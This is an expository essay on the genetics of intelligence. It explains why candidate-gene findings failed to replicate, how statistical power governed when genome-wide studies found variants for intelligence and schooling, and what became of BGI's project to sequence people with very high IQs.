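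The same arithmetic explains how *CHRM2* could fail to replicate after three groups had reported it. At 20% power, a significant result is four times as likely for a real variant as for one with no effect, so each success multiplies the odds by four. Three successes turn odds of 1 to 999 into 64 to 999, or only a 6% chance of being real. The three groups' findings also didn't quite match. In a table of earlier findings, *The ATXN1 and TRIM31 genes are related to intelligence* lists the Minnesota result and one of the Dutch results at different SNPs, and gives p-values between .016 and .04 for seven SNPs from Dick's study. If a result at any SNP in a gene may count as a replication, one is much more likely to occur by chance.

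Researchers could also choose among several tests. Testing a SNP against five unrelated measures gives a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Egan and colleagues reported negative results on word lists and card sorting alongside a positive one on stories, but they put only the positive one in the paper's title.

Journals then preferred positive results, or researchers didn't bother to submit negative ones. According to Chabris and colleagues, nine of the 11 studies of *BDNF* and general ability reported an association. If the gene explained 0.1% of the variance, a study of 382 people would detect the effect about one time in ten, so we would expect about one success in 11. Nine is far too many, unless the effect was so large that Chabris and colleagues could hardly have missed it. Barnett and colleagues found direct statistical signs of publication bias in the *COMT* literature.

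A later count gives the same impression. *Impact of brain-derived neurotrophic factor genetic polymorphism on cognition* (2018), a review of studies of many mental skills, counts about 80 results, of which 25 favour people with two valine copies and 15 favour people with Met. The reviewers took the large number of positive results as a sign that the gene matters. But if the gene had a simple effect, the positive results should favour the same version.

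Finally, small studies overestimate the effects they detect. In a sample of 339 people, the size of one study that linked the gene *DTNBP1* to cognitive ability, a SNP can reach p < .05 only if it appears to explain at least 1.1% of the variance. If the true figure is 0.02%, any significant estimate must be more than fifty times too large. A second team that believes the first estimate will think 800 people are plenty for a replication, but a sample of that size would detect the true effect about 7% of the time. Reported effects therefore tend to shrink after the first study, as Barnett and colleagues found for *COMT*.

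Associations can also fail to replicate because a gene matters only in some environments, or because the SNP is only near the causal variant and is less closely linked to it in some populations than in others. Chabris and colleagues considered both explanations but thought small samples were by far the most plausible one. The other two may explain a few failures, but could hardly explain 31 out of 32.

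### What can be said for the method

Chabris and colleagues did not fault the researchers whose results they overturned. They wrote that it had seemed reasonable to expect large effects when reading DNA cost orders of magnitude more, and that the early studies had too few people "not because of any error in design or execution". *Results of a "GWAS Plus"* (Kirkpatrick, McGue and colleagues, 2014) also describes the candidate-gene method as a focused use of limited resources. For a laboratory that could afford to read only a few SNPs, genes active in the brain were a sensible place to start. Medical geneticists were also using candidate genes at the time.

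The cost of genotyping justifies testing few SNPs better than it justifies testing few people. At the ten pence per marker that Plomin's team faced in 1998, reading one SNP in each of 5,000 people would have cost £500. It was harder to find 5,000 people who had both given DNA and taken a good intelligence test. Few laboratories had such a sample, so most would have had to pool their data, as medical researchers later did. Cost also didn't prevent researchers from using a stricter significance threshold, although with the samples they had, they would then have published almost nothing.

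One candidate gene, *APOE*, did hold up, at least in older people. Deary and colleagues call it the "qualified exception" to the failure of the whole approach. Chabris and colleagues mention a meta-analysis of 77 studies, with 40,942 healthy people, that found a small effect on g. Their own data fit the view that this is an effect of ageing. In the Wisconsin sample, whose participants had taken the test as teenagers, those with e4 scored a negligible 0.04 points higher than the rest. The Framingham sample, with participants up to about 100 years old, would have been the obvious one in which to look for the effect, but it was one of the two samples without data on the *APOE* SNPs, so the study provides little evidence about *APOE* in old age. Researchers had also had an unusually strong reason to pick the gene, because it was linked to Alzheimer's disease.

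Defenders of *COMT* and *BDNF* have less evidence. *Neural substrates of pleiotropic action of genetic variation in COMT* (2009), a meta-analysis of brain scans, reports a large effect on activity at the front of the brain (d = 0.73) and no sign of publication bias. Researchers expected a gene to affect the brain more strongly than behaviour, which is several steps further removed from the gene. This is possible, but the scanning groups in the original *COMT* study had only 11 to 16 people each, and a difference in brain activity that hardly changes test scores can't explain much about intelligence. For *BDNF*, *The BDNF Val66Met Polymorphism Modulates Resilience of Neurological Functioning to Brain Ageing* (2020) cites a meta-analysis of almost 6,000 people in which carriers of the Met variant did worse on memory tests, but the difference was no longer significant among the healthy participants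 alone.

Other researchers tested whole groups of related genes, hoping that many small effects would add up to a detectable one. One team reported that genes for G proteins, which pass signals into cells, were associated with intelligence as a group. *Functional Gene Group Analysis Indicates No Role for Heterotrimeric G Proteins* (2014) reports that this finding did not replicate in any sample, using much the same analysis and better coverage of the genes.

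### When the warnings came

Geneticists knew most of the reasons to doubt candidate-gene results before most of the candidates were proposed. By 1995 those who traced traits through families had a strict rule, which Posthuma and colleagues still used ten years later: a result should count as significant only if chance would produce one that strong in no more than one in twenty scans of the whole genome. In 1996 Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas wrote that association studies would have far more power than the family method "even if one has to test every gene in the genome". This was more encouragement than warning, but it pointed towards testing every gene and setting the significance threshold to match. Risch gave a plain warning about intelligence research in 1998, when he criticised the *IGF2R* result.

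In 2001, the year of the *COMT* paper, John Ioannidis and colleagues published a study of how well genetic associations replicate. In 2002 Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed genetic associations with common diseases and found that, of the 166 studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently. The *BDNF* paper and the first *CHRM2* result came out in 2003, and the "confirmation" of *CHRM2* in 2007. By then Ioannidis had published the general version of the calculation above, in the 2005 paper *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Also in 2005, *Lack of association of the COMT (Val(158/108) Met) gene and schizophrenia* refuted the claim that *COMT* affected the risk of schizophrenia, which Egan and colleagues had made in the same paper as their claim about card sorting.

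Researchers could have foreseen by 2002 that most candidate genes for intelligence would fail to replicate. They could not yet have known how small the real effects were, and someone who still hoped for effects of 1% might have expected intelligence to be an exception. Posthuma and colleagues admitted in 2005 that the search "has not met with large success", but suggested that earlier studies might have used too few markers.

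By February 2010, almost two years before Chabris and colleagues finished their paper, people interested in superintelligence were having this argument too. In the comments on MichaelGR (2010), *BHTV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, readers discussed a video conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the genetics blogger Razib Khan. One question was whether anyone could yet select embryos for IQ. When a commenter named *CHRM2* and *DTNBP1* as known genes for intelligence, another replied that most published findings are false, especially in popular fields.

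## How many people did genome-wide studies need before variants appeared?

With genome-wide chips, geneticists no longer had to guess which genes mattered, but they still had to test enough people. The number needed depends almost entirely on the size of the variants' effects.

### The power formula

The power of a study is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. A University of Helsinki course derives power from the test researchers use for each SNP in a GWAS. They estimate how much the trait changes with each extra copy of one version of the SNP, then divide that estimate by its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, to get z. If the SNP has no effect, z averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. If the SNP explains a share R² of the trait's variance in a study of N people, z averages about √(N × R²), with the same standard deviation.

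A SNP reaches genome-wide significance when z is more than 5.45 above or below zero. If z averages exactly 5.45, the study has a 50% chance of detecting the SNP. To raise the chance to 80%, the average has to be 0.84 higher, or 6.29. N × R² must then equal 6.29 squared, which is about 40, so

N ≈ 40 / R²

| Variance explained by one SNP | People needed | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
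| 2% | 2,000 | The 1998 claim for *IGF2R* |
| 1% | 4,000 | The average if fifty genes made up a heritability of 50% |
| 0.4% | 10,000 | The largest effect in the 2008 scan by Butcher and colleagues |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | The effect Chabris and colleagues assumed for candidate genes |
| 0.02% | 200,000 | The strongest SNPs in the first large GWAS of schooling |

Detecting an effect a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as many people. The formula also holds for very small effects. In *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022) calculated that one of their analyses had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.0015% with 2,574,253 people, close to the 2.6 million the formula gives.

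This table explains most of the delay in finding variants. In 2008 Plomin's group had DNA and test scores from about 7,000 British children. If the largest effects had explained 2%, or even 1%, of the variance in scores, the first chips with half a million SNPs would have revealed them in that sample. The largest effects actually explained about 0.02%, and geneticists needed another decade to assemble a sample of 200,000 people with test scores.

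### Fifteen years of counts

*Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* (Davies, Lam and colleagues, 2018) lists the GWAS of intelligence up to its own. Okbay and colleagues do the same for years of schooling, which geneticists studied as a proxy for intelligence. The table below combines the main entries from both lists with the 2008 scan and two later or parallel studies of intelligence. A hit is a region of the genome, or a SNP largely independent of its neighbours, that reached genome-wide significance. Figures for the two traits in the same row come from separate studies.

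| Year | Intelligence: people | Intelligence: hits | Schooling: people | Schooling: hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4,055 (860 of them in DNA pools) | 0 | | |
| 2011 | 3,511 | 0 | | |
| 2013 | 5,000 | 0 | 126,559 | 4 |
| 2014 | 17,989 | 0 | | |
| 2015 | 53,949 | 3 | | |
| 2016 | 36,035 | 3 | 293,723 | 74 |
| 2016 | | | 405,072 | 162 |
| 2017 | 78,308 | 18 | | |
| 2018 | 269,867 | 205 | 1,131,881 | 1,271 |
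| 2018 | 300,486 | 148 | | |
| 2022 | | | 3,037,499 | 3,952 |
| 2026 | 490,700 | 620 | | |

Each large study of schooling included most of the people from the one before. Both 2018 studies of intelligence relied on UK Biobank, so their 205 and 148 hits largely overlap. The 2022 study of schooling still seems to be the largest.

### Heritability without variants

In *Genome-wide association studies establish that human intelligence is highly heritable and polygenic*, Davies, Tenesa and colleagues (2011) tested 549,692 SNPs in 3,511 unrelated adults and found none that were significant. By the formula, they had an 80% chance of detecting any SNP that explained 1.1% of the variance. One gene passed a test that combined all its SNPs, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe that result as unconfirmed.

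The team then estimated SNP heritability by checking whether people with more similar DNA had more similar scores, across more than six million pairs. By this method, common SNPs accounted for 51% of the differences in fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and 40% of those in crystallised intelligence (learned knowledge, such as vocabulary). Longer chromosomes explained more of the variance on average, as expected if the variants were scattered across the genome.

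These figures were too high. The 51% estimate had a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the data were compatible with values from about 30% to 70%. As samples grew, the estimates fell to 29% in 2015 and to 20–25% in 2017 and 2018. The method also assumes that people with more similar DNA don't have more similar environments. Deary and colleagues write that this assumption fails in some situations, though researchers think the resulting error is negligible.

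Even so, the 2011 result changed the likely explanation for the lack of hits. Butcher and colleagues had suggested in 2008 that the important variants might be rare, with larger effects, and the chips did not cover rare variants well. If rare variants had been the whole explanation, testing more people with the same chips would have wasted money. The 2011 result made that hard to believe, because even a SNP heritability of 20% meant that the chips could capture a good part of the variance. That part had to be spread over so many SNPs that none stood out in a few thousand people, so researchers needed to test more people.

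### Why geneticists studied schooling

In 2011, nobody could gather 200,000 people who had both given DNA and taken an intelligence test. But medical studies routinely ask people how long they stayed in school, because this is cheap to collect, fairly accurate, and closely related to health. Martin, Medland and colleagues (2011), in *Educational Attainment*, proposed using years of schooling to find genes for cognition, citing correlations with test performance as high as 0.8. Their GWAS of 9,538 Australians was large for its time, but could detect only effects of about 0.4% or more.

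Two years later, a consortium studied ten times as many people. *GWAS of 126,559 individuals identifies genetic variants associated with educational attainment* (2013) reports three significant SNPs in a first sample of 101,069 people, and all three replicated in another 25,490. Very few candidate-gene findings had replicated. Each SNP explained about 0.02% of the variance, and each copy was associated with about one more month of schooling. A study of 101,069 people has a 17% chance of detecting a SNP with an effect that small, so the researchers had probably missed about five SNPs with similar effects for each one they found.

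Using schooling as a proxy for intelligence dilutes the genetic effects. Suppose a SNP influences schooling only through intelligence, and the two traits correlate at 0.5. The SNP then explains a quarter as much of the variance in schooling as in intelligence (0.5 squared), so finding it takes four times as many people. Schooling was still the better choice in 2013, because its largest GWAS had 25 times as many people as the largest GWAS of intelligence. The hit counts suggest that the dilution was real. In 2016, about 294,000 people with data on schooling yielded 74 hits, while in 2018 two samples of similar size with test scores yielded 148 and 205.

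Geneticists also used data on schooling to get more out of the intelligence test scores they had. They could take the top SNPs from a GWAS of schooling and test only those in a smaller sample with intelligence scores. With 74 SNPs to test instead of a million, the significance threshold is 0.05 divided by 74, and the number of people needed to detect an effect of 0.02% falls from 200,000 to about 90,000. A later method combined the two traits statistically across the whole genome, keeping the schooling information relevant to intelligence. Deary and colleagues describe a 2018 study that used this method to find 187 regions linked to intelligence, with 248,428 people.

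But people stay in school for many reasons besides intelligence. Deary and colleagues put the genetic correlation between schooling and intelligence at 0.70 to 0.80, so the two traits share roughly half to two-thirds of their genetic variance. Their clearest example of the difference is schizophrenia. Variants linked to higher test scores tend to go with a lower risk of schizophrenia, while variants linked to more schooling tend to go with a higher risk. A researcher who used schooling to measure intelligence would therefore get the direction of its genetic relationship with schizophrenia wrong.

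Other researchers tried to isolate this remainder by subtracting the genetics of test scores from the genetics of schooling, and called what was left "non-cognitive skills". Deary and colleagues doubt the name because the subtraction relied only on UK Biobank's short reasoning test, and what was left still had a genetic correlation of 0.31 with other measures of intelligence.

Family background also contributes to the genetic associations with schooling. One study cited by Deary and colleagues estimated the SNP heritability of schooling at 29% before removing the effects of parents' genes on the home and 17% afterwards, though with a large margin of error. Okbay and colleagues found that adjusting for the parents' DNA roughly halved the association between a polygenic score for schooling and schooling, but made far less difference to a score for cognitive performance. A GWAS of schooling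 therefore has more hits than a GWAS of intelligence partly because it includes more people and partly because it also picks up influences other than intelligence, such as family background.

### Why the hits came late and then all at once

Statistical power stays near zero in small samples, then rises steeply as samples grow. For a SNP that explains 0.02% of the variance, increasing the sample from 3,500 people to 18,000 raises the chance of detection from about one in 500,000 to only one in 5,000. Increasing it from 50,000 to 200,000 raises the chance from 1% to 81%.

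As a simple model of how this affects the number of hits, suppose that intelligence depended on 1,000 SNPs, each explaining 0.02% of the variance, for a total of 20%.

| People | Chance of detecting each SNP | Expected hits | Actual hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,511 | 0.0002% | 0.002 | 0 |
| 17,989 | 0.02% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 53,949 | 1.5% | 15 | 3 |
| 78,308 | 7% | 68 | 18 |
| 300,486 | 99% | 989 | 148 |

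The model correctly predicts the long run of zeros and the sudden rise, but far too many hits in the three largest samples. Most of the real effects must therefore explain less than 0.02% of the variance each, and there must be many more than 1,000 of them. The real curve rises more gradually because the few strongest SNPs pass the threshold first and weaker ones follow as samples grow. A SNP that explains 0.005% of the variance has little chance of passing the threshold in a sample of 300,000 people but a good chance in one of 800,000.

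The schooling studies show more of the relationship between sample size and hits. Between the studies of 126,559 and 293,723 people, the sample grew 2.3 times and the number of hits about 18 times. From 405,072 to 1,131,881 people, the sample grew 2.8 times and the hits nearly eight times. From there to three million, the sample grew 2.7 times and the hits only 3.1 times. Relative to sample size, the number of hits grows fastest just after the first ones appear, and then more slowly.

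East Asian data fit the same pattern. In 2024, *Shared genetic architectures of educational attainment in East Asian and European populations* combined data on 104,722 people from Taiwan and 71,678 from Korea and found seven significant regions. The combined sample was larger than the European one that yielded 4 hits and smaller than the one that yielded 74.

The failure of studies before 2015 to find any variants for intelligence was therefore weak evidence against the method. If effects were 0.02%, the formula predicts that none of those studies would have found one. The null results did rule out larger effects, and each bigger sample reduced the largest effect that was still possible.

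### What a count of hits leaves out

The number of hits depends on how one counts. Davies and colleagues (2018) found 11,600 SNPs that reached genome-wide significance. Most were neighbours that people inherit together, so the team reduced them to 434 "independent" SNPs, then to 178 lead SNPs in 148 regions. A separate analysis of the same people and test scores, which tested whole genes instead of SNPs, found 709 genes. Okbay and colleagues report 3,952 hits for schooling, but only 3,277 with a threshold five times stricter, and 2,925 with a method that tests SNPs jointly to see which ones add new information.

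The choice of traits matters as much as sample size. The study of 269,867 people had more hits than Davies and colleagues' study of 300,486. It combined intelligence tests with scholastic aptitude tests, while Davies and colleagues used only cognitive tests. In 2025, *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture* pooled six traits related to cognition and found 3,842 regions. *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* pooled several measures of learned knowledge and found 78. This roughly fiftyfold difference does not measure how much better geneticists understand one mixture of traits than the other.

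Most of the hits are probably real, at least as associations. Okbay and colleagues checked the 1,271 schooling hits from 2018 in new customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe, and the hits replicated about as often as statistical theory predicted. The early hits for intelligence did less well. Only 11 of the 18 from 2017 were still significant in the 2018 study by Davies and colleagues, although it had almost four times as many people, including some of the same ones. For the other seven to miss the threshold in so large a sample, their estimated share of the variance must have fallen to about a quarter of its earlier value or less. Chance may have inflated the first estimates, or the SNPs may matter more for some tests than for others.

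New hits also tend to be weaker than earlier ones. Okbay and colleagues calculate that the four hits from the 2013 sample together explained 0.03% of the variance in schooling. The 1,271 from 2018 explained 4.0%, and the 3,952 from 2022 explained 7.2%, so three times as many hits explained less than twice as much variance. Polygenic scores that use all the SNPs, not just the hits, explain more. Each copy of the median SNP in the 2022 study was associated with 1.4 more weeks of schooling.

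Researchers haven't learned much more biology from the additional hits, either. Davies and colleagues found that the genes near their hits tended to be involved in forming and developing nerve cells, and were more active in nearly every region of the brain. These findings are reassuring but hardly surprising, and they don't explain why one person reasons better than another. Okbay and colleagues repeated the 2018 biological analysis of schooling with three times as many hits and got very similar, though more precise, results.

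The analysis of 2,574,253 people mentioned above tested for dominance effects, in which two copies of a variant do something other than twice what one copy does, and found none. Finding none in such a large sample means that any dominance effect of a common SNP on schooling must be negligible, which supports predicting a trait by adding up copies of variants.

### What set the pace

At first, the price of reading DNA limited these studies. Butcher and colleagues expected more than 5,000 SNPs from their pooled samples to look promising at p < .01, but could afford to test only 47 of them in individual children. At the £400 per person that Plomin's group had paid for its first chips, reading the DNA of 200,000 people would have cost £80 million, more than anyone was going to spend on the genetics of intelligence.

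Medical researchers paid for most of the genotyping, for their own reasons, as chips became cheaper. One of the two consortia behind the 2018 study by Davies and colleagues was CHARGE (Cohorts for Heart and Aging Research in Genomic Epidemiology). Many of its participants had taken cognitive tests because the researchers were interested in ageing.

None of these medical studies was nearly large enough on its own, so geneticists formed consortia. Each group ran the same analysis on its own participants and shared only its estimate of each SNP's effect. The consortium then averaged these estimates, giving more weight to larger samples. *Evaluating the Causal Association Between Educational Attainment and Asthma* lists some of the groups behind the 2016 schooling study, including 777 Austrians, 1,619 Germans and 3,212 Icelanders. Measurement varied between groups, especially for intelligence,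 because they had used different tests. This probably did less harm than one might fear, since different sets of tests give much the same g.

UK Biobank then provided by itself the kind of large sample that consortia had spent years assembling. The largest GWAS of intelligence grew from 78,308 people in 2017 to about 300,000 in 2018, mostly because of this database. According to *Enrichment of genetic markers of recent human evolution*, it supplied 195,653 of the 269,867 people in the study with 205 hits. The UK Biobank participants had all taken the same test, and their DNA had gone through the same laboratory procedures.

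Almost all the growth in the sample for schooling between the 2018 and 2022 studies came from 23andMe customers, whose number in the analysis rose from about 365,000 to 2.3 million. These customers pay to have their own DNA read, and many agree to answer questions for research, so getting another million people's years of schooling required little more than a question on a form.

Nothing comparable happened for intelligence. The company had no test scores for most of its customers, and about 40% of UK Biobank's participants had never completed the reasoning test. In March 2025, *Multi-Ancestry Transcriptome-Wide Association Studies of Cognitive Function* still described the 2018 study of 300,486 people as the largest available GWAS of general cognitive function. Van den Berg and colleagues used a larger sample in 2026, but it relied partly on estimates of the missing scores.

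Unreliable test scores also increased the number of people needed. About 40% of the variance in UK Biobank's reasoning scores is noise or temporary variation, judging by how poorly people's scores match when they retake the test. A SNP that explains 0.02% of the variance in a perfectly stable score would explain only 0.012% in this one, so finding it would take about 330,000 people instead of 200,000. A longer test would have reduced the number needed, but the reasoning test was only a small part of a long programme of medical measurements.

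## What came of the plan to sequence people with very high IQs?

Some researchers thought they could find variants for intelligence with far fewer than 200,000 people if they studied people with very high IQs. Plomin had tried this in the 1990s with a few hundred very bright children and a few thousand markers. BGI, a sequencing company in Shenzhen (formerly the Beijing Genomics Institute), planned to try it with thousands of people and sequence their entire genomes.

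### How the project began

The project's director, Zhao Bowen, was a high-school dropout. The Wall Street Journal's *A Genetic Code for Genius?* (2013) reports that in 2007 Zhao began skipping afternoon classes in Beijing to clean test tubes at an agricultural laboratory, where he also helped sequence the cucumber genome. He then joined BGI full time, and the following year the company put him in charge of a new cognitive genomics unit.

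Zhao first wanted to collect DNA from pupils at China's best high schools. *Scientists seek to unravel the mystery of IQ* (Tam, 2010) describes a plan to compare 1,000 of them with 1,000 children of average intelligence. Yin Ye, BGI's vice-president, told Tam that the researchers had already made some discoveries about IQ genes but that it was too early to make them public. It is hard to see what these discoveries could have been, because Zhao later said that the school plan had failed. Parents did not want their children to give blood.

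Hsu, then at the University of Oregon, visited BGI in the spring of 2010 and helped Zhao and others launch a different study. They collected saliva instead of blood and looked for people who had already done exceptionally well in exams and competitions. In China they approached students at training camps for the physics, mathematics and informatics Olympiads. Hsu guessed that these students had IQs of about 145. The Shenzhen government agreed to pay half the cost, and BGI said it would pay the rest.

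The American recruiting drive began in August 2011 with a talk at Google. Hsu's post announcing it, *google genetics and intelligence* (2011), set the entry standard just above three standard deviations, or an IQ of 145, which about one person in 740 reaches. The slides for the talk, Hsu's *Investigating the genetic basis for intelligence*, list several ways to qualify automatically. Volunteers could qualify with scores of 800 in mathematics and 760 in the verbal section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or 800 and 700 in the GRE, its equivalent for graduate school. They could also qualify with a doctorate from a top American department in physics, mathematics, electrical engineering or theoretical computer science, or with an honourable mention in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. In return, BGI would give volunteers their own genetic data.

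Some people who qualified thought it had been too easy. In *Get genotyped for free (If your IQ is high enough)*, a thread on LessWrong, they pointed out that about one in twenty people who took the GRE got full marks in mathematics. Christopher Chang, who worked on the project at BGI, replied that the team knew this and therefore also required a very high verbal score. A commenter on Hsu's blog raised a more serious problem. People who volunteer for such a study may differ from other bright people in traits such as curiosity or interest in getting a doctorate, and comparing them with ordinary people would pick up the genetics of those traits too. The person who replied conceded that no study with volunteers could avoid this, and that researchers would have to replicate any finding in some other way.

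By February 2013 the website had attracted about 500 qualifying volunteers, though one participant remembered early talk of 10,000. Plomin contributed samples he had collected from about 1,600 people for his own research, nearly three-quarters of the total. Most of the DNA came from outside China, although newspapers presented the project as Chinese.

### How much more one very bright person can reveal

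Take a SNP that explains 0.02% of the variance, about as much as the strongest ones for intelligence. If half of all its copies are the favourable version, each of those adds 0.3 IQ points, or 0.02 standard deviations. Among people with an IQ of 160, the favourable version will be slightly more common than in the population, because having it made such a score slightly more likely. If genetic effects simply add up, its frequency rises by roughly

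p(1 − p) × a × k

where p is its frequency in the population, a is the effect of one copy in standard deviations, and k is how many standard deviations the group is above average. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 4, or 0.02. The favourable version makes up 52% of the copies in the very bright group and 50% in everyone else.

The gap in a variant's frequency between ordinary people and people k standard deviations above average grows in proportion to k, and the number of people needed to detect the gap falls with its square. So with plenty of ordinary people for comparison, each high scorer adds as much statistical power as k² people in an ordinary GWAS.

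| Average IQ of the group | Frequency of the favourable version | Worth of each person, in ordinary people | People needed to find a 0.02% effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 50.5% | 1 | 200,000 |
| 130 | 51.0% | 4 | 50,000 |
| 145 | 51.5% | 9 | 22,000 |
| 160 | 52.0% | 16 | 12,500 |

This large saving explains why Hsu compared the participants to people 6 feet 9 inches tall, but it wasn't enough. In the talk at Google, Hsu assumed 2,000 very bright people and 4,000 controls. With those numbers, chance typically shifts the difference between the groups by about one percentage point. The real difference of two points would look mildly interesting, but genome-wide significance requires a difference of more than five points, so the study would have had about one chance in 3,000 of detecting the SNP.

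A sample of 2,000 people with an average IQ of 160 and twice as many controls is equivalent to about 21,000 people in an ordinary GWAS. Having so few controls reduces the benefit by a third. The 2014 study of 17,989 people had no hits, and the 2015 study of 53,949 had three. BGI could not simply have recruited more people, because only about one person in 30,000 has an IQ of 160 or above. The whole United States had roughly 10,500 such people in 2013, fewer than the 12,500 in the last row of the table.

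In the slides, Hsu forecast an expected total of only 3.51 hits for the study, assuming that variants for intelligence were as common and as strong as those for height. About 60% of that total came from common SNPs with effects of 0.06 or 0.07 standard deviations per copy. Each such SNP would explain around 0.2% of the variance, ten times as much as the strongest ones later found for intelligence. With realistic effects, the expected number of hits would have been close to zero. Nobody could be sure of this in 2011, and height was a sensible guide because geneticists had by then found about 200 regions associated with it.

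There was also a chance that very bright people carried rare variants with large effects. Hsu told Tam that scanning SNPs gave only a crude picture and that BGI could afford to read the whole genome. Judging by one volunteer's comments, though, BGI read each letter only about four times on average, which is a cheap way to sequence many people but makes rare variants in any one person hard to tell from sequencing errors.

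### A million genomes, if someone tested the people

"Even if our planned study fails," Hsu told Tam, GWAS of 100,000 or a million people were "right around the corner". This optimism came largely from BGI's machines. In a post that Discover quotes in *The genomics future is almost now*, Hsu reported hearing from BGI's director that the company would soon sequence 1,000 human genomes a day and could make a profit at $5,000 each.

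In *g and genomics* (2011), Hsu announced a talk in Taiwan on 9 May 2011. In what appear to be the slides for it, he predicted that 100,000 to a million people would have their full genomes sequenced "within next few years". By August, in the Google slides, he had changed this to "within next 5 years", or by 2016. He expected national science agencies to pay the roughly $1 billion needed. Both versions included a capitalised "IF": the genomes would reveal a good fraction of the additive variance in intelligence only if someone also collected enough data on these people's traits.

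The date was too early. UK Biobank released whole genomes for about 200,000 participants in 2021 and for nearly all half a million in 2023. These releases only partly met Hsu's condition, because UK Biobank had limited data on intelligence. Sequencing also mattered less than Hsu expected, since researchers had already used cheap genotyping chips to find hundreds of variants by 2018.

### Machines, a takeover and missing data

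In February 2013 Zhao told the Wall Street Journal that the data would be ready in three months, and hoped to publish the first findings that summer. The same month BGI emailed volunteers to say they could expect their own results in May.

On 18 March BGI completed its purchase of Complete Genomics, an American sequencing company, according to a timeline from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. BGI now had its own sequencing technology but still used machines from Illumina, the market leader. Illumina had opposed the purchase "ostensibly on national security grounds", Hsu wrote in August in the post *Dreams of DNA machines* (2013). He added that relations between the two companies had got worse and that "our project has not escaped collateral impact". BGI had at least finished sequencing the volunteers whose samples were sent in by about September 2012.

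Those volunteers were still waiting for their data. One joked on LessWrong that the study might be a ploy to design a virus that would kill only clever Westerners. The expected date on the project's website moved from May to July, but July was only a placeholder because nobody knew the real date. The team had checked the files it could have sent out in June and found a serious flaw. The files did not distinguish between places where a person's DNA matched the standard human genome and places that the machines had failed to read.

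Some volunteers eventually downloaded their genomes. One received a file of about 131 megabytes and another a file of about 500 megabytes. BGI explained that the number of entries could vary widely from person to person. When BGI sent these files, it had not yet finished more than half of the volunteers' data.

After that the project faded. According to a listener's summary of a later podcast, Hsu blamed BGI's attempt to build a rival to Illumina's machines, saying the company made disastrous decisions and nobody looked after the high-IQ study. The timing fits, since BGI released its first desktop sequencer in 2015. Zhao also left the company.

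BGI seems never to have published any findings about intelligence from the 2,200 genomes, positive or negative. A remark by Plomin's own team supports this. In *Fine mapping genetic associations between the HLA region and extremely high intelligence*, Zabaneh, Krapohl and colleagues (2017) say they could not repeat their analysis in a second group of extremely intelligent people because no such group was available. BGI had recruited about 500 such volunteers, and Plomin would have been among the first to know if its data had been usable.

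The lab's most useful product was probably software. In 2015 Chang and colleagues published a much faster version of PLINK, a standard program for analysing SNP data. Zabaneh and colleagues used it in their 2017 study.

### What Plomin's bright Americans showed

Plomin's group meanwhile analysed its own high-IQ sample. In *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation*, Spain, Pedroso and colleagues (2015) studied people who had taken part as children in Duke University's Talent Identification Program, which gave gifted 12-year-olds the college entrance exams that most Americans take at about 18. The researchers invited the top 1% of a group that was already roughly the top 3% of the population, and collected cheek swabs by post. After quality checks, they compared 1,409 of these people with 3,253 ordinary people from a twin study in Minnesota.

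The Wall Street Journal and Cossins, in *Probing the Genetics of Intelligence*, had instead reported that the samples Plomin gave to BGI came from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an older project now at Vanderbilt University. Spain and colleagues do not mention BGI, so nobody outside the two teams can be certain how far the samples overlap. The journalists may well have confused the two programmes. Both gave college entrance exams to gifted children, a Vanderbilt researcher was a co-author of the 2015 paper, and the sample sizes are close, with about 1,600 people in the press reports and 1,759 in the paper before quality checks. If these were the same people, Plomin's results are a fair guide to what BGI would have found in most of its sample.

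Spain and colleagues used a chip that reads variants in the parts of genes that code for proteins. They tested 70,112 variants that change a protein or affect how a cell assembles the instructions for making one, and none reached genome-wide significance. The variant with the strongest association was in *PLXNB2*, a gene that may help neurons move to their places in the developing brain. This variant appeared to explain 0.16% of the variance, but it was not significantly associated with intelligence in samples of 4,072 and 6,461 British children, although the effect had the same direction in both.

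Together, the variants accounted for 17.4% of the variance in people's underlying tendency towards high intelligence, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The researchers called this an upper bound, because a variant inside a gene can also pick up the effects of neighbouring variants outside it. No single variant gave a reliable result. In 2011, Davies and colleagues had found the same contrast between combined and individual results in ordinary people.

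The study's power depended on how high these people's IQs really were. Spain and colleagues converted the exam scores into an average IQ of 176 and estimated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a variant that explained 0.15% of the variance. Those two figures are consistent under the k² rule. But the paper also described the group as the top 0.03% of the population, which on a normal curve would have an average IQ of only about 156. At that average, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is about 0.28%, nearly twice as large. Zabaneh and colleagues, working with almost the same people, gave the cut-off as an IQ of 147 and the power as 70% for an effect of 0.25%, which fits the lower average. On either estimate, the study could reliably detect only effects many times larger than 0.02%.

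Spain and colleagues found that fewer rare variants than expected went with high intelligence, a discouraging result for anyone who hoped to find genes for very high intelligence. Among the 467 rare variants with at least weak evidence of an association, those more common in the high-IQ group outnumbered the rest by 3.4 to 1, but chance would have produced a ratio of 6.4 to 1 because the two groups differed in size. The researchers could not rule out differences in ancestry, but they thought the most likely reason was that rare changes to proteins usually do harm.

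If so, very bright people differ from others partly in the harmful variants they lack, and such variants are hard to find. Suppose one person in 500 carries a particular variant. A group of 2,000 ordinary people would contain about four carriers on average, but about 2% of such groups would contain none by chance. With tens of thousands of rare variants to test, finding no carriers of one variant among 2,000 very bright people would be almost no evidence that it is harmful.

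Zabaneh and colleagues also searched a region of chromosome 6 that is full of immune genes and that ordinary chips cover poorly. They found one SNP that passed a threshold set for that region alone, but it did not replicate in six other studies. The whole region accounted for about 0.3% of the variance.

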